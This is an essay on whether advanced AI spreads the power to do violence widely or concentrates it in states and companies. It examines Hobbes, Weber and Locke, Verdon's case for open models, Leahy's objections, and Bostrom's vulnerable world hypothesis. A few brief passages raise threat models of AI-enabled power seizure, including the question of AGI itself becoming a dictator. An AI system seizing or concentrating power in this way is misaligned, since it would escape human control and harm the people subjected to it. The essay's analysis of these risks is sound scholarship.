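# Advanced AI and the power to do violence: spread among many or concentrated at the top

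## Violence between peers, violence from above, and the power gradient

The debate over advanced AI and violence is about who will be able to use force, and against whom. Some people expect the danger to come from many actors, such as terrorists, criminals or small states, gaining abilities that only large governments used to have. Others expect it to come from a few governments and companies that pull so far ahead that nobody can resist them. Both fears are old, and people on each side still use concepts that political thinkers developed centuries ago.

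### Hobbes, Weber and Locke on force

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people differ in body and mind, but never by enough to make anyone safe, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining with others. Because people are roughly equal in strength, two who want the same field can each hope to get it, and so they become enemies. Each also knows that the other may attack, which makes it reasonable to attack first, even for someone who would be content with a modest share. Some people also fight over reputation. Hobbes called this condition war, by which he meant a period when everyone knows that others are ready to fight, even if no one is fighting. People don't farm or build during such a period because they can't count on keeping what they produce.

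Hobbes thought promises could not end this war because nobody had the power to enforce them. Small alliances could not end it either, because a few extra fighters on the other side would tip the balance and invite an attack. His remedy was for everyone to hand over their strength to one man or one assembly, powerful enough to frighten them all into keeping the peace. He allowed that such a power could also arise by conquest. *AI and Leviathan Part II*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), interprets Hobbes's problem as what economists call a negative externality, a harm that one person's conduct does to others.

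The German sociologist Max Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the state by this common power, as a community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory. The monopoly covers only legitimate force, so muggings do not refute it, because nobody recognises a mugger's right to use force. Private guards do not refute it either, because they act with the state's permission. Weber argued that to keep this position, rulers need a staff that obeys them, partly from belief in their authority and partly for pay and honour, and they need the material means of force. Lords whose followers owned those means had to share power with them. The modern state took shape as monarchs took the means of war and administration away from such followers.

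In Hobbes's agreement, the subjects make promises to one another and the sovereign promises nothing. John Locke objected to this in *Second Treatise of Government*. He wrote that people who protect themselves from polecats and foxes would be foolish to feel safe while lions devour them. He also argued that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than someone exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men, because the commander's will is no better than anyone else's and his force is 100,000 times greater. Locke still wanted a government. His core premises, according to the encyclopedia article *Second Treatise on Government*, include restraints on arbitrary power and the people's right to revoke the social contract when rulers abuse it.

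### Two directions of violence

Peer-to-peer violence is harm that people, groups, firms or states do to others whom they have no power to command. A knife fight between neighbours is an everyday example. A terrorist who used an AI model to design a pathogen and killed thousands of strangers would also be committing peer-to-peer violence, because he would have no power to make them obey him.

Top-down violence is harm or coercion by those in a commanding position against people who cannot effectively resist. Prison guards commit it when they beat an inmate, and a government would commit it if it used AI to read every citizen's messages, identify the organisers of a protest and send armed drones after them.

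This is a working distinction, and some cases cross it. A war between two evenly matched states is violence between peers on a huge scale, but it becomes top-down violence once one army has disarmed the other and occupies its cities.

The power gradient is the difference in capability between the strongest actors and everyone else, a phrase that the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon also uses in his case for open AI. It needs a "between whom", because an actor can be far ahead of one party and behind another. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, map power among people, the state and enterprises, and they treat certain AI systems as a fourth actor. They also separate five forms of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. If only human actors count, four relations matter most for violence:

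- **State and citizen.** Hobbes and Locke argued about this one. The state normally has far more physical force, and the open question is what restrains it.
- **Firm and citizen.** A company has little physical force of its own, since Weber's state permits it only so much. It has other holds on people, through jobs, information and services, and these would matter more if the company also controlled machines that can use force.
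- **Firm and state.** A government that rents its most capable AI from a company is in something like the position of Weber's lord, whose followers owned their own weapons. It may have to share power with its supplier, or else take the supplier over.
- **State and state.** Hobbes compared kings to gladiators, with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another. He thought this less miserable than war between individuals, because kings protect their subjects' industry while they glare across the frontier. That comfort is weaker if one king can suddenly overwhelm the rest.

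In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could upset the balance of power that keeps societies free. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the corridor, the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to hold it in check. AGI could push a country out of the corridor into a "despotic Leviathan", where much better surveillance and control give the state more power over its citizens. It could also lead to an "absent Leviathan", where the state loses power and legitimacy relative to private actors who have AGI.

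### Floor, gap and accountability

People who argue about the power gradient often mix up three things: what the weakest actors can do (the floor), how far ahead the strongest are (the gap), and who can stop the strongest and how (accountability).

A hypothetical example shows the difference between the floor and the gap. Suppose a citizen starts at 1 and the state at 10 on the same scale of strength. AI then makes both stronger, in one of two ways.

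| | Citizen | State | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 to 1 |
| After AI, case A | 10 | 1,000 | 990 | 100 to 1 |
| After AI, case B | 10 | 50 | 40 | 5 to 1 |

The citizen's strength grows tenfold in both cases. In case A, both the difference and the ratio between the state's strength and the citizen's grow. In case B, the difference grows but the ratio shrinks, so people could disagree in good faith about whether the gradient is getting steeper. If strengths simply add up, the ratio is the number of citizens who must join forces to match the state. That number rises from 10 to 100 in case A and falls to 5 in case B. Hobbes similarly wrote that no fixed number of allies makes people secure, because the number they need depends on the enemy they fear. He added that a crowd gains little from its size when everyone in it follows their own judgement, so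 adding up strengths overstates the citizens' combined strength.

Now suppose that anyone with a strength of 8 can kill a city. In both cases, only the state could do that before AI, and every citizen can afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns worlds of roughly this kind. In case A, both fears come true, with strangers more dangerous to one another and the state harder to resist.

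An exchange on an online forum concerns whether a minimum standard of living matters more than the gap between those at the top and everyone else. In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Felix argues that advanced AI will make some ultra-destructive weapons cheap and nearly impossible to defend against. He sees no realistic alternative to a central authority that keeps such weapons from everyone else, because deterrence breaks down as the number of armed parties grows. He thinks ordinary people would probably be all right under this authority, because AI would make goods so abundant that a few mildly generous rulers could keep everyone in comfort. In his view, welfare depends on whether the poorest reach an absolute threshold of comfort.

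One respondent to the post rejects nearly all of this, writing that people also have an urge to dominate others and that comfort does not last long for people without the power to secure it. The respondent would watch the "Gini coefficient of power", named after the standard measure of income inequality. The respondent credits firearms with the rise of democracy, because rulers had to take the masses into account once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight dead. By that reasoning, cheap offensive weapons are a good thing. The respondent gives no evidence for this history beyond the example, and says little about what ordinary people might do to each other with weapons that kill thousands. Still, the argument exposes a weak point in Felix's case, since his floor guarantees comfort, and a comfortable person may have no means of resistance. The respondent also distinguishes the ability to defeat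 the strongest actors from the ability to hurt them. In this view, a handful of people will never defeat the strongest actors but may be able to hurt them, and a credible threat to do so is enough to win some consideration.

Accountability is separate from both, because a strong state can still have people who can stop it. Two governments could outgun their citizens by the same margin while one answers to courts and voters and the other to nobody. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes prompted by exchanges with Nora Ammann, sorts the existing checks into three kinds. The formal checks are law and elections. Hard power is a check as long as money, military force and the ability to earn a living are spread among several actors. The soft checks are access to information and the advantage that truth often has over lies.

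These checks support one another, and the writer worries most about formal checks where hard power and the ability to make sense of events are already concentrated. A court order is harder to enforce against a government that controls every armed machine. A wide gap can therefore weaken the means by which people hold a state to account, though it does not prove that the state is unaccountable. The same notes distinguish deliberate power-seeking from concentration that nobody planned, which can happen, for example, when technology changes much faster than the election cycle.

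### Two priors about where AI takes power

A prior is the belief someone holds before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Two reasonable people with different priors can see the same evidence, change their views in the same direction, and still disagree about which future is more likely. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that AI keeps power spread out, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. Both then see an event that is twice as likely if AI concentrates power. By the rules of probability, the first should drop to about 67% and the second to about 11%.

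Most of this dispute is between people who start from two different priors. One prior is that AI keeps power spread out, because capability gets cheaper and many people acquire it. Felix relies on something like this when he says that better algorithms quickly reduce the cost of training an advanced system.

The other prior is that AI concentrates power in incumbents, the governments and companies that already hold the most AI capability, computing power and money. *Extreme power concentration*, a research map published on the forum LessWrong, argues that holding power used to require the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall, whereas AI agents could be far more loyal. It adds that AI lets capital replace labour, and fewer people own capital than can work. A runaway lead in AI research would concentrate power further, though the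 argument does not depend on one.

Neither prior settles which outcome would be worse. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2025) describes two camps. One sees AI risk as basically a risk of anarchy. It wants central control because improving a bioweapon used to take one of the best biologists in the world, and in future perhaps anyone with a language model could do it. The other camp fears that a few officials, companies or countries will control AI, and through it how a whole population deals with the world, so it wants decentralisation.

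Ngo, who leans towards the second camp, placed those who fear anarchy mostly among Democrats and East Coast elites, and those who fear concentrated power mostly among Republicans and West Coast elites. Readers objected that the American left also fears concentrated corporate power, and pointed to its interest in antitrust law. Ngo agreed about companies but maintained that government insiders find it hard to oppose the growth of state power, and that the ones he talks to lean towards the camp that fears anarchy.

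His pairing of fears with remedies leaves out a step. A fear of concentration supports decentralisation only when combined with a belief about how AI distributes power if nobody intervenes. Suppose two people both dread a world in which a few actors hold all the force. One thinks AI spreads power if left alone, so she opposes government licences and access controls as the most likely cause of concentration. The other thinks AI favours incumbents by default, so he expects a hands-off policy to produce concentration and wants laws that bind the strongest companies and the state itself. Despite their shared fear, they will vote against each other on almost every bill. People who mainly fear anarchy can split as well, since someone who expects incumbents to keep the dangerous capabilities anyway has less reason to demand strict controls on everyone else.

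Positions can be more mixed than this. Noosphere89, a commenter on Ngo's essay, warned that people in power would have very large incentives to get rid of everyone else unless institutions share their citizens' values to an unprecedented degree. But the commenter also thought it necessary to prepare for worlds where human survival requires restricting open-source AI and possibly centralising development.

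A group's public position may also differ from what its members want. Ngo had presented Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, as a champion of decentralised control over information. One commenter replied that Musk and other wealthy technologists are the people who gain from centralisation. Ngo answered that he should have distinguished the group's platform from its members' motives. He wrote that it might be more accurate to say they favour decentralisation until they can centralise power themselves. He called that probably a bit too cynical, since he thought part of Musk believes in decentralisation on principle, but he did not expect that part to win.

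## The case for wide access: open AI keeps power spread

Guillaume Verdon is probably the best-known defender of the view that AI will keep power spread out if governments leave it open. He is a physicist who worked on quantum machine learning at Google before founding Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips. Under the pseudonym Based Beff Jezos, he also co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to progress as fast as possible. In a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), shortly after Forbes revealed his identity, he defended open models, which anyone can download and run, as a protection against tyranny.

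### Verdon's argument

Verdon made his case in pieces over almost three hours. Put together, it has five premises:

1. When people hold too much centralised power, they do horrible things with it.
2. A hierarchy in which a few people control many parts of society fails as soon as someone corrupts those few.
3. If the government and the big AI companies get too close, they could form a cartel that has AI while nobody else does. The difference in power between them and everyone else would be huge.
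4. AI will improve quickly but without a sudden runaway, so whoever is behind can stay close to the leaders.
5. Liability and competition will make AI reliable, so safety does not require central control.

He concludes that the priority is "a near equilibrium of capabilities", with open models not far behind the leading companies.

Verdon draws the first premise from history. He calls it a "data-driven prior" and contrasts it with fears of rogue AI, which he thinks owe more to films like *The Terminator*. He worries that a centralised structure becomes a target for anyone who wants to take it over, so the good intentions of its first owners don't protect people for long. He therefore wants a "separation of AI and state", though he does not accuse today's leaders of wanting tyranny and says some people in big tech are good. Verdon also argues that keeping AI secret from rival countries, as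 some people want, would throw away America's advantage over them, which is the variety and adaptability of its free market.

The second premise borrows from quantum error correction. A quantum computer stores information in quantum bits, which heat or stray radiation easily disturbs. Engineers therefore spread each piece of information over many bits, so that it survives damage to a few. Verdon thinks powerful people are unreliable in a similar way, because they change, become corrupt and take bribes, and that society can survive this if many people share control.

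A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the benefit of sharing power. Suppose each ruler has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt, independently of the others. If three rulers decide by majority vote, the chance that at least two are corrupt, and so control the vote, is 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), compared with 10% for a lone ruler. With five rulers, the chance of a corrupt majority is below 1%.

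This only works if the faults are independent, because one bribe or ideology that reaches all five rulers cancels the benefit. The parts also have to be good enough to begin with. Verdon explains elsewhere in the interview that, below a certain quality, extra quantum bits add more errors than they remove, though he doesn't apply this threshold to people. A difference that matters more for violence is that one person with a deadly pathogen can do harm alone, while one corrupt member of a majority vote can't.

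Verdon gives the example of OpenAI, where a few board members dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and, in his view, could have brought down the company. The example is awkward for him because the board was supposed to be a check on the chief executive, who returned within days after staff and investors revolted.

### Why the speed of progress matters so much

Verdon doubts that AI will have a fast takeoff, in which one system improves so quickly that nobody else can catch up. He expects "one big exponential", as success attracts more people and money, which bring more success. He also thinks the physical world will slow AI's progress, because even a very intelligent system needs many costly experiments or simulations before it can control matter.

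Much of his case depends on this. Suppose open models always trail the leaders by six months. If capability doubles every six months, the leaders are always twice as capable. But if capability grows hyperbolically, approaching infinity at a fixed date, the leaders are 1 + 6/*m* times as capable, where *m* is the number of months left until that date.

| Months left | Leaders' advantage, exponential growth | Leaders' advantage, hyperbolic growth |
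|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 7 times |

No real capability becomes infinite, but even a short burst of growth like this would let the leaders pull far ahead of rivals who had kept up for years. Someone who expects such a burst can't rely on open models to preserve the balance of power.

Fridman raised the worry that AGI might be like nuclear weapons, too hard to engineer for someone working in a basement. Verdon answered that his movement wants to avoid this. He said the supply chain for AI hardware is another weak point, because Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips and ASML makes the lithography machines. So he accepts that open models are not enough if a few companies control the hardware. His remedy is a wider range of hardware, which is also what his company hopes to sell.

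### Liability, markets and a right to own AI

Verdon relies mostly on customers and courts to keep AI safe. He thinks whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expects that buyers will then avoid unreliable systems, and that outside auditors will appear because buyers want proof of reliability. Fridman read him a proposal from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that companies and governments should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Verdon called the figure arbitrary and said organisations would spend what they needed to.

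He fears rules that incumbents write for their own benefit. He called safety "the perfect cover for centralization of power", because someone can always ask for a little more safety, until the government watches everything.

A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the two sides differed mainly on whether markets align AI by themselves. Markets reward products that do what the buyer wants. This discourages faulty products but not misuse, because a terrorist also wants a product that works. Liability does little to stop terrorists either, since it deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. Verdon also places the liability on whoever deploys the system, which seems to exempt a company that only published the model.

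In late 2024, the libertarian magazine Reason asked in the headline of its interview *Guillaume Verdon* whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms, which many of its supporters value as a check on tyranny. By analogy, citizens would have a right to own and run AI, and the government could not reserve it for itself and a few approved companies.

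Verdon had already complained to Fridman about President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which he thought would put open models under government control and make everyone register their chips. He overstated what was in it. The order required companies to report if they trained very large models or owned very large computing clusters, and it asked officials to study open models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

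Other writers have since made the comparison with gun rights. Boyle (2025), in *The Right to Bear Technology*, called her subject America's "other Second Amendment". *OSD 384*, from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, opens with the claim that someone can agree AI is dangerous and still oppose regulating it. That position is easier to defend than the claim that AI is harmless, just as defenders of gun rights don't argue that guns are harmless.

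### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also oppose keeping AI in a few hands, but they don't share Verdon's politics or his enthusiasm for speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the slow process in which organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

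If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a lab that pulls ahead in research doesn't quickly gain an advantage in the wider world, so rivals have time to copy its methods, and courts and regulators have time to react. Verdon reaches a similar conclusion because he expects steady exponential growth, but Narayanan and Kapoor could be right even if the models themselves improved very suddenly.

They use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that try to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that such policies are brittle, because a single leak or theft can defeat them. The policies also reduce competition, so more of society depends on the same few models and one flaw can affect everyone. They compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Verdon makes the same point about corrupted nodes, but draws on quantum physics. The same risk applies to open models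 if most people build on the same one.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to make society more resilient instead of pursuing nonproliferation. A model that writes an email often lacks the information to tell whether the sender will use it for marketing or for fraud, so they would put more of the defence in email filters and browsers. Unlike Verdon, they support a good deal of government action, including transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also take risks such as mass surveillance and concentrated power seriously.

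Their essay leaves out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That is a large gap in a debate about violence. The reasons for slow adoption may also be weaker for secret police and criminals, who matter most here. A hospital can't use a tool that often misdiagnoses patients, but a secret police force may not mind arresting the wrong people. Criminals also don't wait for a regulator's approval.

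### The companies that want open models

Verdon's equilibrium depends on someone paying for the open models. Training one close to the best closed models costs far more than hobbyists can afford, so large companies, which have their own reasons for doing so, have supplied many of the open models.

In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open models would help to stop power from concentrating in a small number of companies. He also acknowledged that openness served Meta's interests. The company doesn't make its money by selling access to models, so it loses less than its rivals would by giving them away, and he didn't want it to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as it had depended on Apple's. Meta could stop releasing open models if doing so no longer served its business. A year after the letter, Zuckerberg wrote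 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release.

Verdon wants open models to narrow the lead of the strongest actors, but Zuckerberg's argument about safety depends on that lead. He wrote that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep small bad actors in check.

Nvidia also gains from open models. It publishes some itself, in its Nemotron family, but makes most of its money from the chips that run AI. The largest AI companies can afford to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon do. Thousands of smaller organisations running open models have to buy theirs, so Nvidia benefits when AI is spread more widely.

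The investor Ben Horowitz also believes that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition. In *Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discuss a growing push to restrict these models and what would happen if a handful of companies came to dominate AI. Horowitz co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups that would have to buy access from those companies if they could not use open models. The firm has also backed Mistral, a French company known for its open models.

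### Leahy's objections

Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Verdon for almost three hours in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). A viewer who leaned towards Verdon's side wrote about it in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, and a commenter who sided with Leahy disputed most of what the viewer wrote.

Leahy started by asking whether any technology should be banned. According to the viewer, Verdon took about ten minutes to respond and eventually agreed that some might have to be. That shifts the dispute from principle to which technologies are dangerous enough to ban.

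Leahy later asked whether the blueprints for the F-16 fighter jet should be public, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be. Someone who would keep the blueprints secret needs a reason to release an AI that can produce them. Verdon resisted hypotheticals like this, and his broader reply was that it was too early for restrictions. A better reply is that someone with the blueprints still needs a factory, engines, fuel and a trained pilot, so publishing them would mostly help other governments. Even the commenter who defended Leahy didn't think the F-16 was a great example. Leahy's question is much harder to answer for malware or a pathogen, where the design may be most of the work.

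Near the end, Leahy compared the development of AI to repeatedly rolling dice with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, so that "eventually you roll death". The arithmetic is sound if the risk stays the same, since a 1% chance of disaster per roll becomes a 63% chance over 100 rolls. But if people learn enough from each roll to halve the risk of the next, the total risk stays below 2% however many times they roll.

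Verdon said he also wanted better policy and institutions, but that it was "far too early". Leahy asked how anyone would know when the right time had come, and Verdon had no criterion. The viewer defended Verdon, arguing that people can reassess as AI develops and slow down if it starts to look dangerous. Leahy's defender compared this to ignoring a comet with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a century. The viewer objected that Leahy's question seemed to assume AI will move too fast for people to react later. The disagreement therefore came back to the speed of progress, on which Verdon's case also depends. Leahy's dice analogy is a problem for closed development too, because a company that keeps its models secret still takes the risk.

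Leahy also objected to Verdon's praise of competition at every level. He pointed out that people can compete peacefully only because competition has limits and the state will use force against anyone who settles an argument with a gun. His example was shooting an opponent, which even his defender found inappropriate. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay on the same subject, explains that the state's monopoly on violence is meant to make violence come from "a short list of knowable sources". People can then learn the rules and stay safe, even under unjust laws.

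Verdon complained about Leahy's example but seemed untroubled by it. He answered more generally that institutions already have too much central control and that society needs a balance of power. He has a point, because a state can have a monopoly on violence and still be unpredictable. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought Charles I partly because it thought he had broken the rules that bound him.

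Verdon opposes a monopoly on AI, but he doesn't ask for an end to the state's monopoly on violence. A government can normally keep its monopoly on violence without having one on AI, just as it doesn't need to own every computer. The two become hard to separate only if AI is itself a weapon.

### Does the lesson of past tyrannies apply to AI?

History is good evidence about what people do with unchecked power, and people will own and direct AI systems for some time, so to that extent Verdon's prior applies to AI. It may even be too mild if AI frees rulers from needing other people's cooperation. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs will not need humans.

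Fridman asked whether AGI might itself become the dictator. Verdon thought not, because he believes a single controller always performs worse than a layered system. If 10,000 employees all reported to one chief executive, he said, even an AI in that job would struggle to take in all the information and direct everyone. Fridman replied that this mostly described human systems, and hoped AGI would not fail in some way that humans don't. Verdon answered that competitors had always appeared so far, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral. That is evidence against a monopoly by one company, but little evidence of how AI systems would behave if they could copy themselves and share everything they know, which no human bureaucracy has been able to do.

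Verdon also uses his prior inconsistently. When Fridman asked for the probability that AI kills most people, Verdon said the world was too chaotic for anyone to estimate such things. A few minutes later he said that abuse of concentrated power was much more likely than the scenarios that worry AI pessimists. If the world is too chaotic for the first estimate, he should also be less sure of the second.

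More importantly, the prior covers only one part of the decision. If, for example, concentrated power is 40% likely when governments restrict AI and 20% likely when they leave it open, and it leads to tyranny half the time, open access cuts the risk of tyranny from 20% to 10%. That is worth doing if it adds less than ten percentage points to the risk of an equally bad disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. The history of tyrannies helps us estimate only how often concentrated power leads to tyranny. It doesn't show how much open models would reduce concentration, and it can't show what happens when millions of people can cause mass death, because they never could before. History also includes civil wars and failed states, which Hobbes would have counted as evidence against spreading power.

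### Can a citizen with a model resist a state?

Suppose a dissident and her government both download the same open model. She runs one copy at home, while the government runs a million and also has tax records, phone locations and a police force. Publishing the model has removed one of the government's advantages and left the rest. The government can also use every improvement volunteers make to the model, and any closed systems it has.

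The model is still useful to her. She can use it to check official claims, secure her phone, search leaked documents or prepare a legal case, and no company can cut her off or report what she asked. No one can recall the copies once they have spread. The model protects her best against a power that depends on controlling information. In one of Verdon's darkest scenarios, for example, a small group has AI and convinces the public that it never existed. Ben Brooks claims more modestly in Berkman Klein Center's *Real Threat Behind Closed AI Models* (2026) that open source can make the "information economy" more transparent and competitive. But better information alone will not stop a government that is willing to shoot protesters.

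Supporters of a Second Amendment for AI could reply, like the forum respondent who credited firearms with the rise of democracy, that citizens only need to be able to hurt the state. But an ability that frightens an army would also let one citizen kill many others, so the better AI deters top-down violence, the more dangerous it makes peer-to-peer violence. Wide access is easiest to defend when an ability protects people without letting them do much harm, as with private communication and software repair. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (April 2026), Verdon still made the broader case for openness against Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who favors speeding up defensive technologies in particular.

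## The case for restricted access: dangerous capabilities in many hands

People who want to restrict access to advanced AI argue that once one person can destroy a city, it isn't enough for most people to use AI harmlessly, as Verdon and other supporters of open AI can reasonably assume they will. Everyone's safety then depends on the most dangerous person with the means to destroy a city, and the more people have the means, the more dangerous that person is likely to be.

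### Glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy.

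In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and bombs based on it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why until some of them worked it out, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The authorities would then have had to confiscate glass and batteries while extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious blew up cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live with police raids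 and on-the-spot executions. In his pessimistic version, civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
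2. **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when their own security is at stake.
3. **Diverse motivations.** Many people and governments act out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. He doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

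Bostrom calls easy nukes a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation. A more destructive technology can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, tried to obtain both nuclear and biological weapons.

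### Watching everyone, everywhere

Bostrom supports some modest precautions, such as background checks in certain laboratories. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that fewer people own DNA synthesis machines. Such measures work while a weapon requires rare equipment or skills. They would be useless against his hypothetical "easy nukes" because everyone already has the ingredients. Threats of punishment also don't stop someone willing to die.

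That leaves two general remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to catch anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what each wearer is doing and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that, at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

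The other remedy is global governance. If a single country refused to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, someone there could release a pathogen that kills billions elsewhere. The other countries would need a way to make it comply, and a way to stop one another from using such weapons in war. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will on the rest would be enough.

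### Anyone can attack anyone

The legal scholars Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum developed a similar fear by looking at existing technologies. In *Innovation's Darker Future*, Wittes (2010) imagined a graduate student in 2025 who secretly recreates the smallpox virus with equipment he found online and alters it to infect even people the government rushes to vaccinate. In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum (2015) extended the argument from biotechnology to computer networks and robots. In one of their scenarios, a business rival who is on holiday in Provence uses a robotic spider to kill someone in the shower.

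Wittes and Blum describe a world of "many-to-many threats and defenses", in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. They think this threatens the bargain Hobbes described, because a state that can no longer protect people loses its claim to their obedience.

Wittes and Blum want to strengthen the state. Kathryn Urban's *Book Review*, from American University, explains their comparison with the Roman Empire, which built roads for its soldiers and citizens and then had to patrol them because bandits used them too. Wittes and Blum want governments to patrol computer networks in the same way, and manufacturers to build safety features into their products, as carmakers do with airbags. They argue that security doesn't always reduce liberty, since airport screening is intrusive but lets people fly safely.

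Airports are easy to screen, however, because all passengers pass through a few checkpoints, where officers look for a short list of objects. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has a similar checkpoint, because it can see every request. An open model running on someone's own computer has no such checkpoint, so a government that wanted to screen its use would have to watch the computer.

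*The Future of Violence* also acknowledges, according to US Air Force officer Cameron Pringle's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, that fear of "little brother" (other citizens) may gradually replace fear of Big Brother and make people more tolerant of powerful police. The same technologies could then create super-empowered states as well as super-empowered individuals. People may accept a wider gap in power between state and citizen in exchange for protection from their peers.

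Bostrom asks far more of the state than Wittes and Blum do. They want to make attacks rarer, while he is considering weapons for which even one failure to prevent an attack could be too many. Urban also criticizes Wittes and Blum for not explaining how international policing could become much more than liaison through bodies like Interpol. Bostrom wants global governance to fill that gap.

### The arithmetic of many actors

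Bostrom notes that when many actors each have some independent chance of doing something, the chance that at least one does it approaches certainty as their number grows. The formula is easy to derive. Suppose there are *N* actors, and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Each one refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If they act independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

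1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table uses a *p* of one in ten million. The figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real value of *p*.

| Actors | Chance of a catastrophe in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

When the risk is small, it is roughly *N* times *p*, so ten times as many actors mean roughly ten times the risk. Even with a million actors, there is a 37% chance of no attack in ten years, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that wide access is safe. No attack like the one in Wittes's story was publicly reported in 2025, but that alone doesn't show whether such attacks are nearly impossible or only fairly unlikely.

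The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, but real attackers follow the same news and copy one another. Suppose that *p* is zero in nine years out of ten, and rises to one in a million in the tenth because of a war or a new ideology. The average is still one in ten million. For a million actors, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, but the chance of two or more rises from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Clustered attacks are especially bad in the easy-nukes world, where many cities would have to be destroyed to devastate civilisation. For a pathogen that kills billions at once, the chance of at least one attack is what matters.

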